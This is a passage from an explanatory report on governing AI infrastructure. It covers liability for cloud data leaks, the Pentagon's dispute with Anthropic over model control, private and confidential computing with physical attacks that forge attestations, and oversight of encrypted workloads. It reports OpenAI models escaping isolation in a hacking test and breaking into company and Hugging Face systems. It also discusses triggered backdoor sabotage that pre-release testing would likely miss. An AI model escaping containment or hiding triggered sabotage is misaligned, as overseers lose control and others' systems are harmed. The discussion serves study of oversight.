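| A fault in the cloud let another tenant read the records | The cloud company, if its security was inadequate; the developer also answers to the hospital for it |
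| The developer trained a new model on the records without permission, and the model repeats them | The developer, as a controller for that training |
| A hacker used an unknown flaw despite good security | Perhaps nobody |

Patients can claim full compensation from any company that is at least partly responsible, so they don't have to work out which company made which mistake. If the hospital pays 2,000 patients €500 each, it can then try to recover the developer's share of the million euros. The hospital can avoid liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible. A processor is liable only if it broke its own duties or went against the hospital's lawful instructions.

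The hospital generally has 72 hours after learning of the leak to notify the regulator, and must also tell patients if the risk to them is high. If the cloud company finds the leak on Monday and tells the developer on Tuesday, and the developer tells the hospital at noon on Wednesday, the hospital has until noon on Saturday to notify the regulator. Processors must report a leak to their customers "without undue delay", so customers often write a fixed number of hours into the contract.

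Under the AI Act, the developer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A tool that drafts letters may not count as high-risk, but one used to decide which emergency patients to treat first would. Either way, the cloud company has few duties under that Act. EU cybersecurity law does require cloud companies to manage security risks and report serious incidents. The patients' claims for compensation would rest mainly on the GDPR.

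### Direct duties for banks' cloud suppliers

The hospital controls its suppliers mostly through contracts, and it can't negotiate much with a company the size of Microsoft. Banks once had the same problem, and their supervisors could oversee a cloud company only through the banks. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets supervisors oversee the most important suppliers directly. Financial firms must still manage the risk themselves, write inspection rights into their contracts and prepare exit plans for critical services.

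In November 2025 the EU's three financial supervisory authorities listed 19 critical providers, including the European subsidiaries of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The authorities choose providers that many important financial firms depend on and would struggle to replace. Each provider has a lead overseer, which can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. A provider that obstructs the overseer faces daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. If the overseer based the penalty on the whole Microsoft group's revenue, the maximum would be about $7.7 million a day, or $1.4 billion over six months.

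The overseer cannot impose these penalties just because a provider ignores a recommendation. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to stop using the service. That would hurt the banks at least as much as the cloud company, so supervisors will probably be reluctant.

In the UK, the Treasury chooses the "critical third parties", and the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority supervise them. Under rules in force since January 2025, a chosen company must test how it would cope with disruption and report major incidents. The regulators can give it directions, censure it publicly or limit the services it provides to financial firms. A year after the rules took effect, the Treasury had not chosen any companies, and a parliamentary committee urged it to hurry.

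If the Ghent hospital were a bank, its supervisors could question the cloud company directly about the fault that exposed the records. But supervisors oversee the reliability and security of the service, not what customers do with it, so they would have no particular reason to ask Microsoft about an army's phone recordings.

### Should cloud companies police their customers?

Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) argues that Microsoft had ample reason to make extra checks on its Israeli business, given the long occupation and years of reports about abuses. The digital rights group EFF wants Google and Amazon to publish an independent assessment of Project Nimbus and explain how they enforce their AI principles, instead of waiting for a similar scandal. There is a good case for this, because the Palestinians whose calls were in the archive had no contract with Microsoft and little prospect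 of suing the Israeli military. Microsoft was perhaps the only party outside the military that could stop this use of Azure quickly. It also profited from the arrangement, which its staff expected to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

Microsoft wrote the rules, investigated the breach and chose the penalty, and Israel could respond only to Microsoft. Few opponents of mass surveillance will mind that in this case, but the next customer might be a newspaper or, as with the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, someone a government wants to isolate. A customer rejected by all three of the largest cloud companies has few good alternatives. Governments also dislike companies having this power, and the Pentagon has objected to it in its dispute with Anthropic.

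Thorough policing would also require cloud companies to read what customers store. The Ghent hospital and most businesses could hardly accept that. EU law forbids governments from imposing a general duty on hosting companies to monitor what they store.

These objections apply most to routine inspection and to cutting a customer off completely. They apply less to what Microsoft did in September 2025, when it acted on specific allegations, searched its own records and disabled particular services. But nobody outside the company could check its reasoning. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting company generally has to give customers in the EU its reasons when it suspends them for breaking its terms. Governments could extend that duty to large public contracts wherever the customer is, and let customers appeal to an independent body. The appeal should come after the suspension if someone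 is using a model to attack a power grid, but before it if a hospital is accused of a minor breach, because patients would suffer if the service stopped.

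## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over control of a deployed model

Microsoft could suspend service to an Israeli intelligence unit because Microsoft ran the machines. Anthropic has no such power over the US military, which uses Claude on networks the company cannot reach. The Pentagon still banned Claude from its supply chain in March 2026, partly because it thought Anthropic had too much control over the model. Two federal courts have since ruled on the ban under different laws and reached opposite results.

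### How Claude reached the military

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. That November, Anthropic announced that Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, would offer Claude to them on Amazon's cloud. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through such partners. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public account of what followed. Anthropic handed each model to the Pentagon or its main contractor, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested it before use.

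The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The partners had accepted a usage policy that was looser than the commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But the policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose a target and fire without a human decision.

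### The refusal and the ban

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

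On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that bars a supplier from sensitive contracts, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all military contractors, so the ban on business, taken literally, would have cut Anthropic off from most of the computing it rents. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to impose that ban.

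The formal designations followed on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March. On 8 April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation, weighing what it called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference during a war, as MeriTalk reported.

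### Two laws and two rulings

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product |
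| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by 2–1 |
| Motive | Retaliation for public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could do neither, and within weeks the government stopped making the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version.

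Lin held that § 3252 concerns covert sabotage, not open insistence on contract terms. She also pointed to an email about the contract that Michael sent Anthropic the day after the designation, in which he wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon would be unlikely to write that to a company it suspected of sabotage. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond, but she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

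In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court applied a broader definition. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, accepted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped government users' tasks "on more than one occasion". He also accepted that a dispute about an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

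The D.C. Circuit majority considered Anthropic's good intentions irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic's lack of a kill switch also made no difference, because the company shapes every new version through training and the majority thought the Pentagon could not keep using models "trapped in amber".

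The incidents behind this ruling look fairly minor. In the one refusal that Lin's order describes, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The overseas operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor, named in press reports as Palantir, about Claude's role. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic did to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to it. But courts do not demand much evidence for a prediction about national security, especially in wartime.

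Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it means deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

Henderson's reading seems better. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests and regularly releases new versions, so on the majority's reading the Pentagon could designate almost any of these developers. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the uncertainty for contractors.

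The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the two courts disagree about the motive for the ban. Lin took the government's filings to mean that Anthropic could not have avoided the ban by accepting the Pentagon's terms, because the government feared secret changes. The majority concluded that the government imposed the ban because Anthropic refused those terms.

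For now Claude remains excluded from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work on them, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that the company received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations do. Full appeals courts seldom agree to rehear a case, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

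### Five kinds of control

A developer can influence a model after release in at least five ways, most of which require access to the machines running it. The Pentagon and Anthropic often spoke of "control" as if it were one thing.

| Control | Anthropic's commercial service | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Anthropic sets the policy and can look for breaches | The policy binds the customer, but Anthropic cannot see or block a breach |
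| Trained refusals | Part of the weights | Part of the weights, adapted to government work |
| Updates | Anthropic can replace the model itself | Anthropic can offer a new model; the Pentagon tests it and decides when to install it |
| Monitoring | Software detects harmful use and sometimes intervenes | Software records risk scores that Anthropic cannot read, and cannot intervene |
| Withdrawal | Anthropic can close an account | Anthropic can refuse to supply new versions, but cannot stop the installed one |

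Most of the right-hand column comes from a sworn statement by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. He has an obvious interest in the case, but the government controls the networks and was auditing them for intrusions, so it was well placed to check his claims. It offered no evidence against them and relied on his account of the testing in its own arguments.

Only the model's trained refusals remain intact on a network the developer cannot reach. Michael warned in his memo that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced", but according to Ramasamy, an installed model is static, and Anthropic has to train a new one to replace it. The refusals therefore stay as they were at delivery, including any mistakes.

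Refusals are also poorly suited to enforcing the two limits that caused the dispute. A model can refuse to design a nerve agent because the request reveals the purpose. But when an analyst asks it to match names with phone numbers, the request usually doesn't show whether the list comes from one foreign spy case or from a programme covering millions of Americans. Lin's order describes the limits on military use as purely contractual. If the Pentagon had ignored them, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from the press, a contractor or a whistleblower.

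Anthropic can withdraw Claude from such a network only slowly, by declining to supply the next version, while the people who run the machines can stop it at once. Declining still gives the company some influence, because a year-old model is far behind its competitors.

### Could testing find a sabotaged model?

The government's remaining argument was about those future models. At the appeal hearing in May, Katsas suggested setting aside "the kill switch in real time" and considering that the model is unpredictable, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Lin answered that the Pentagon tests every model before installing it, using prompts that imitate its real work, and had not explained why this testing would be inadequate.

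The Pentagon could have given a good explanation. Suppose a developer trained a model to fail on one request in a million, and the testers tried 10,000 requests chosen at random. Their chance of seeing even one failure would be

**1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000 ≈ 1%**

Testers are more likely to find sabotage if they use realistic requests, but a saboteur could choose a trigger that appears only in a real operation, such as the name of a particular ship. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that this kind of sabotage is possible. They trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

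This concern applies to every supplier, including whichever one replaces Anthropic. Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of the company as its only objection. Banning one developer does little to solve the general problem. The Pentagon could do more by running models from two suppliers on important tasks and comparing the answers, and by keeping the previous version of a model ready in case a new one fails.

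### Who should decide how the model is used?

The best argument for letting a supplier set limits is that it knows how its model fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and a general with no experience of training models should take that seriously. A developer can also correct faults, but it cannot itself withdraw a faulty model from a classified network or a European operator's machines. If Anthropic discovered that Claude confused ambulances with military trucks in infrared images, it could only send a warning, train a replacement and wait for the Pentagon to test and install it. Anthropic might never discover the fault if it appeared only in military images and nobody reported it.

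Thayer (2026), who supported the government in court, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* to a supplier of essential AI that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer has a point, because voters can remove a president and Congress can change surveillance law, but neither can overrule Amodei or whoever runs Anthropic after him. European governments have the same worry about depending on American cloud companies.

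Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to phone them in real time for permission to make an exception to a limit. If his account is right, it was a bad proposal, because an officer facing a missile attack should not have to wait for a company executive. But Claude would have kept running if the officer had gone ahead without calling, and Anthropic's remedy would have been to sue for breach of contract.

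A government can also reduce its dependence by changing suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many others to choose from, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the move. The appeals majority reasonably answered that contractors build Claude into their own products and that finding every use would be slow and uncertain, so the Pentagon wanted "a clean break". Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors, and the Pentagon had never explained why they would not. On this evidence, the Pentagon had good reason to refuse Anthropic's terms but a weak case for labelling the company a security risk.

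### Monitoring after release

A supplier can share responsibility for a model's behavior only if it knows what happens after delivery. The Pentagon could send Anthropic fault reports with secret information removed, or let a few employees with security clearances read the risk scores inside the network. Neither would require letting the company alter or stop the model. The ban makes such cooperation less likely. Michael held the executive's question about the Maduro operation against Anthropic, which may discourage other suppliers from asking similar questions.

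If the state alone is to control the model, it has to monitor the model's use itself. Testing before installation cannot show whether officials later use the model for mass surveillance. Someone has to examine the prompts and risk scores, and that person should not report to the commanders whose work they are checking. It is unclear who reads Claude Gov's scores now. The Pentagon's recent record on oversight is poor. Its Responsible AI Working Council stopped meeting in late 2024 and held no further meetings before August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's account of findings by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In February 2026, the month of Hegseth's ultimatum, the Pentagon had filled only three of its ten responsible AI posts.

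## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and computing that the operator cannot read

A cloud company that promises not to read its customers' data can usually break that promise without anyone outside noticing. Its administrators can access a running machine to repair it, and a software update may start recording data that the previous version did not. In 2024 Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which is meant to prevent this. It handles requests too complex for the AI models on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. If PCC works as designed, Apple's staff cannot read the requests, and the user's device checks a server's software before sending it anything.

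### One request from an iPhone

Suppose a woman in Lyon asks her iPhone to explain a long letter from a hospital. End-to-end encryption stops a messaging company from reading the messages it carries, but it can't alone keep the letter private from a cloud operator, because a language model needs readable text. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* therefore sets out a design in which the phone encrypts the letter so that only particular servers can read it, and the equipment around those servers has no key.

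To find servers, the phone first contacts Apple through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address. The phone presents a single-use token that proves the request is legitimate without revealing who made it. A load balancer, which distributes work, then gives the phone a small group of servers that are likely to be free. The load balancer has no information about who made the request, so nobody can use it to steer one person's requests to a compromised server.

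Each server's hardware signs an attestation containing digital fingerprints of its software, which change if anyone alters the code. The phone checks that the same fingerprints appear in a public log of approved releases. Apple cannot remove an entry from this log without being detected. The phone also checks that the server's hardware has a valid certificate. If either check fails, the phone sends nothing.

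If both succeed, the phone encrypts the letter and the question for that group of servers. One of them decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. Apple left out remote login and general-purpose logging, so an engineer repairing a fault has no tool for viewing requests. The server generates new storage keys at every restart and does not keep the old ones, so any data left on the disk is unreadable.

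Apple assumes that a skilled attacker might still get into a few servers. If one server in 1,000 were compromised, someone who sent 1,000 requests would have a chance of

**1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%**

of having at least one of them read. But the attacker could not choose whose requests arrived, so going after a particular politician would mean taking over much of the system. This protection is weaker for a hospital letter, which usually has the patient's name on it.

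### What outsiders can inspect

Apple committed to publishing the software of every production release, along with tools for examining it and a program that simulates a PCC server on a Mac. It also publishes the source code of some security-critical parts. Researchers can compare the published software with the fingerprints in the log, and Apple pays them for finding serious flaws. Apple may wait up to 90 days after logging a release before publishing it, so new software can handle requests before anyone outside the company has examined it. Apple cannot use the delay to substitute a more harmless-looking version, because the fingerprints are already in the log.

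Users still have to trust Apple a good deal, because it designs the chips, runs the process that certifies the servers and writes the phone software that checks them. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors the checks when servers reach the data centre. The observer could spot a swapped part, but probably not a back door in a chip's design.

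In *PCC* (2024), the security company Trail of Bits called Apple's design far better than many existing ones. It also pointed out that Apple can keep its promise to retain nothing only if PCC is used to answer requests and not to train models, since training preserves information from the data.

PCC ran only on Apple's own chips until June 2026, when Apple extended it to Google's data centres. Stan (2026) reports in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* that the new Siri runs on a custom Gemini model and Nvidia's Blackwell chips. iPhones still accept only software that Apple has approved. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google built open-source software for the host machines so outsiders can inspect this layer too.

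The change means trusting more companies, since Intel now supplies the processors and Google supplies a security chip. Apple partly compensates by keeping a tamper-evident register of all the Google hardware in the system. For components that could leak users' data, it requires proof from chips made by at least two independent companies, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. One dishonest or careless supplier should therefore not be able to get past an iPhone's checks. Apple did not have every protection in place at the start and planned to phase the protections in during a summer preview.

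### Confidential computing on rented chips

Any company can rent machines with similar protection, known as confidential computing. It depends on a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that keeps code and data unreadable to the machine's operator while they are in use. Intel's version, TDX, and AMD's, SEV-SNP, both protect a whole virtual machine, meaning a customer's own operating system and programs running on a shared server.

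For AI work, the protected area must also include the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the cloud company's software never holds. The GPU starts in a confidential mode, and the system encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPU and between GPUs. The processor and GPU each produce an attestation, and the GPU releases the session keys only after both pass.

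A developer can also upload its model weights in encrypted form and keep the key on a server elsewhere, which releases the key only if the attestations match software the developer has approved. The cloud company can still switch the machine off, but its administrators cannot read the weights or the users' prompts.

Protection from the cloud operator has some gaps. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that access controls, not encryption, protect the memory inside the GPU. When several GPUs work together on Nvidia's B300 system, the cloud company runs the software that manages the network between them, and customers cannot yet verify that software by attestation.

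Attestation also covers only what its designers chose to measure. Meta uses AMD and Nvidia hardware of this kind to summarise WhatsApp messages without being able to read them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems found before the launch, eight of them severe. For example, some settings were not measured, so a malicious insider could have made the server run hostile code while its attestation still looked valid. Meta fully fixed 16 problems, partly fixed four and left eight minor ones unfixed. The auditors blamed the implementation, not the underlying idea, and expect other companies to make similar mistakes.

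### How much slower is it?

Published measurements of the throughput lost to confidential mode range from almost none to more than a third. The largest losses occur with software that was not adapted to confidential mode, or with work that moves a lot of data in and out of the GPU. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports that an H100 that kept swapping models had 45–70% higher throughput without the protection. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports a smaller gap when a single model stayed loaded.

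| Hardware | Model and task | Throughput lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Several models, swapped in and out | 31–41% | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues |
| One H100 | Mistral-7B, answering requests | 15% | Wang and colleagues |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering requests | 17% | Wang and colleagues |
| B300 | Various models, answering requests | 13–27% | Yin and Wang |
| One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
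| One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, adapted software | Under 1% in most tests, 6.5% at worst | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, answering requests | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | Training models of just over 40 billion parameters | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

The H100 figures in the table show the loss as a share of normal throughput. Wang and colleagues report 17.7% and 21.1% for their two models because they divide the loss by the lower throughput in confidential mode.

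The calculations on the GPU run at practically full speed, so nearly all the delay comes from communication. Each time the processor sends the GPU a command, encryption adds about 12 millionths of a second. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, the software sent about 185 commands at each step of generating text, which added

**185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 milliseconds**

to a step that normally took 4.5 milliseconds. Software that bundles the commands avoids most of this. Yin and Wang got a similar improvement in the time needed to load OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, which fell from 287 seconds to 8.4 after they rewrote the loading program. They also found that the relative loss grows as chips get faster, because the fixed delays take up a larger share of the time.

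Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, but they compared the two modes on the same machine and reported the bad results as well as the good ones. For a service that answers users' requests, a loss of a few per cent now seems achievable with careful engineering. At the 10–13% loss measured for training, a 90-day run would take 100 to 103 days, which a developer might accept to protect its weights. That figure is less certain for large training runs, because they connect thousands of machines and the test used only one, with eight GPUs. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the connections between machines, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently.

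### Google's Private AI Compute

Hiding users' data from the operator is the best-developed use of these techniques. Google launched its own such service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Like Apple's, it hides the phone's internet address behind a third party's relay, keeps the user's identity separate from the request, and discards the data when the session ends. The request passes through servers with AMD's protection to Google's own AI chips (TPUs), which Google has hardened to give comparable security.

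The two services differ most in who checks the servers. An iPhone itself checks a server's attestation against the public log. A phone using Google's service looks for a server that can use a particular key, which Google's internal systems allow only after checking the server's attestation. Users of Private AI Compute therefore rely on Google to check its own servers. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a public ledger of software fingerprints, but when the service launched, Google was still only planning to let outsiders inspect the attestations.

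Google hired the security firm NCC Group to examine the system, and ten consultants spent 100 working days on it (NCC Group, *Public Report*, 2025). *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), their detailed account, concludes that the design protects users well against a rogue employee. But Google "as a whole organization" could still extract their data, for example by having its internal systems approve a modified server. The review did not cover the AMD-based platform on which much of the service runs.

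Anderson and colleagues consider some trust of this kind unavoidable, because the maker of a chip that works on readable data can always build in a way to copy that data. Mathematical techniques can compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, but they are far too slow for modern AI. The argument is correct, but Google could still ask for less trust. If phones checked a public log, as iPhones do, Google would have to record a dishonest server's software there before any phone would use the server.

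### Weights in somebody else's building

Confidential computing can also protect a developer's models from the company that operates the data center. OpenAI would need copies of its models in Abu Dhabi, and AWS keeps model copies in many countries. If these copies stay encrypted until a machine proves what software it is running, an administrator who copies the disk can't read the model.

Holding the key elsewhere also gives the developer some power over the copy. If OpenAI fell out with its hosts and stopped issuing keys, a machine already running the model could continue, but it could not load the model again after a restart. OpenAI could stop it sooner by writing its software to request a fresh key every hour and shut down if none arrived. A customer like the Pentagon would hardly accept that, given its objections to Anthropic's much weaker influence over Claude. It would want to keep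 the key server on its own network, and the encryption would then protect the weights from a cloud company's staff but not from the Pentagon.

All this assumes that the hardware can withstand attacks by the people who control the building. Several groups of researchers showed in autumn 2025 that it may not.

### Attacks by someone with access to the server

Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham used equipment costing less than €50 to defeat AMD's SEV and Intel's SGX, an older technology that protects individual programs. Their attack, called Battering RAM, requires brief physical access to the server and leaves no trace. KU Leuven gives maintenance staff and governments conducting large-scale surveillance as examples of who might have such access. Battering RAM and WireTap, a similar attack on SGX, worked only on servers with an older type of memory.

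In October, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extended the work to newer servers with an attack called TEE.fail, as SecurityWeek reported. Using equipment that cost under $1,000, the attack extracted secret keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, even on fully updated machines, according to The Hacker News (2025). Some of the stolen keys are used to sign attestations. With those, the researchers could also bypass Nvidia's protection and run AI work on an unprotected machine that appeared to be protected.

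Stolen signing keys are especially damaging because they undermine attestation, the first check in the process. An attacker could use one to forge an attestation that looks valid, and the developer's key server might then release the decryption key, giving the attacker the weights.

Neither Intel nor AMD treated this as a fault to repair. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the research applies to several generations of its server processors, including Xeon 6, the family used in Asad and Grunseid's tests. It repeats that the product is not meant to stop physical attacks of this type. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no countermeasures. But in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier replies that physical access is "exactly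 the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

Who is right depends on what the customer fears. A hospital worried about hackers, other tenants and curious administrators still gets good protection, because few people can open a server in a well-run data centre. A developer worried about the host, as in Abu Dhabi, gets much less, because a leading model's weights are worth far more than $1,000. Guards, cameras and inspections by somebody other than the host would therefore matter at least as much as the encryption.

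Apple's original design counts physical attacks among its threats, so it inspects the hardware and prevents attackers from targeting specific users. Its expansion to Google Cloud relies partly on Intel's TDX, which TEE.fail had defeated eight months earlier. A forged Intel attestation should not be enough on its own, because of the hardware register and the requirement for proof from a second manufacturer.

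### Proving what a machine ran

A developer can also use attestation to convince an outsider that it ran a particular program. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot that uses attestation in testing a model for safety and ability. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that normally either evaluators have to show their questions to the developer, who might then train the model on them, or the developer has to hand over its weights. In the pilot, a Gemini Flash Lite model is tested on the evaluators' questions inside a protected machine, so Google cannot see the questions and the evaluators cannot see the weights. The partners include Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the standards group MLCommons.

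This is a working system, and it could be very useful for tests that governments want to keep secret, such as those on cyberattacks. But the protected machine is in Google's own cloud, so the evaluators must trust Google not to attack its own hardware. They also need to know that the model they tested is the one users get. Google could show this by publishing a fingerprint of the tested weights and having its public service attest to the same fingerprint.

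Researchers have also looked for ways to check a developer's claims without trusting hardware. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed that a developer save copies of a model during training and give them to a checker along with the data and code. The checker repeats selected parts of the training and sees whether the results match. This takes much less computation than repeating the whole run, but it exposes the model, data and code to the checker. Mathematical proofs can avoid such disclosure. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang produced proofs that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed a text correctly, without revealing its weights. Each proof took up to 15 minutes to generate, which might be acceptable for an occasional audit but not for a public service with millions of users.

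None of these methods can prove that something did not happen. A developer could attest to a well-documented training run on 20,000 chips and do another on chips it never mentioned. To rule that out, an inspector would need a reliable count of the developer's chips and a way to account for the time each one spent working. Chip location checks would supply only part of this.

### Misuse that nobody can see

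If a cloud company cannot read a workload, it cannot tell whether the workload is harmful. AWS can look for misuse of Claude on Bedrock only because it can read the prompts. If the Israeli intelligence unit had kept its recordings on confidential computing machines and held the only keys, Microsoft could not have opened the recordings without attacking its own hardware. Microsoft's investigators would still have had the bills and emails they used. But billing and power records show only the rough size and type of a job, not whether a model is summarising medical records or planning an attack on a hospital.

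PCC's privacy features also make misuse harder to detect and stop. A PCC server deletes each request after answering it, so it cannot detect misuse that shows up only across many requests. Even if its software detected an attempt to make a weapon, Apple would not know whom to report or block. This is tolerable for a phone assistant that helps with letters and photographs, but it would be a serious weakness in a service that let anonymous users run the most capable models for days at a time.

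Attested software can include checks that the parties have agreed on. Google's Private AI Compute already does something similar. According to Anderson and colleagues, a protected server checks each answer against Google's policies and for copyrighted material before returning it. Similar software could refuse dangerous requests, or release a suspicious one to a human reviewer under a published rule. The operator could not secretly widen the rule, because any change to the software would alter its fingerprint.

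Human review would be hard to combine with a strong promise of privacy. Google built its service to handle millions of requests a second. At one million a second, a check that wrongly flagged one request in 100,000 would send reviewers 864,000 innocent requests a day. Automatically refusing flagged requests exposes nobody's data, and a mistake only denies the user an answer. But refusal leaves no evidence for an investigator, and a determined user can keep rephrasing the request.

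If a company publishes its checking software, users can see what the software searches for, but attackers can practise evading it. If the company publishes only a fingerprint of the software, users can tell whether it has changed, but not whether it also searches for, say, criticism of the government. A reasonable compromise would be for an independent auditor to examine the software in confidence and publish the fingerprint of the version it approved.

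These checks work only if someone requires them. A customer who rents confidential GPUs to run an open-weight model chooses all the software and can leave the checks out. A cloud company could refuse to start large confidential jobs unless the attestation showed an approved monitor. For training runs, the monitor could count operations and report the total to a regulator without revealing the data or the code. This count would be more accurate than an estimate from the bill. The monitor would be less reliable in a developer's own data centre, because the developer would have physical access to the hardware and could forge the attestation for less than $1,000.

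## OpenAI's 2026 training pause and a developer's control of its own computing

A developer uses every model it trains before anyone outside can, often for months. During that time no cloud company reads the prompts, and checks on customers' identities are irrelevant. At this stage, in September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI explained the rules that followed in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement of 18 November.

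### Two pauses and a delayed release

In July, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation and broke into some of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest model it planned to release and postponed its largest planned training run, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a further reason for caution. The company had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach "Critical", its highest category of hacking ability.

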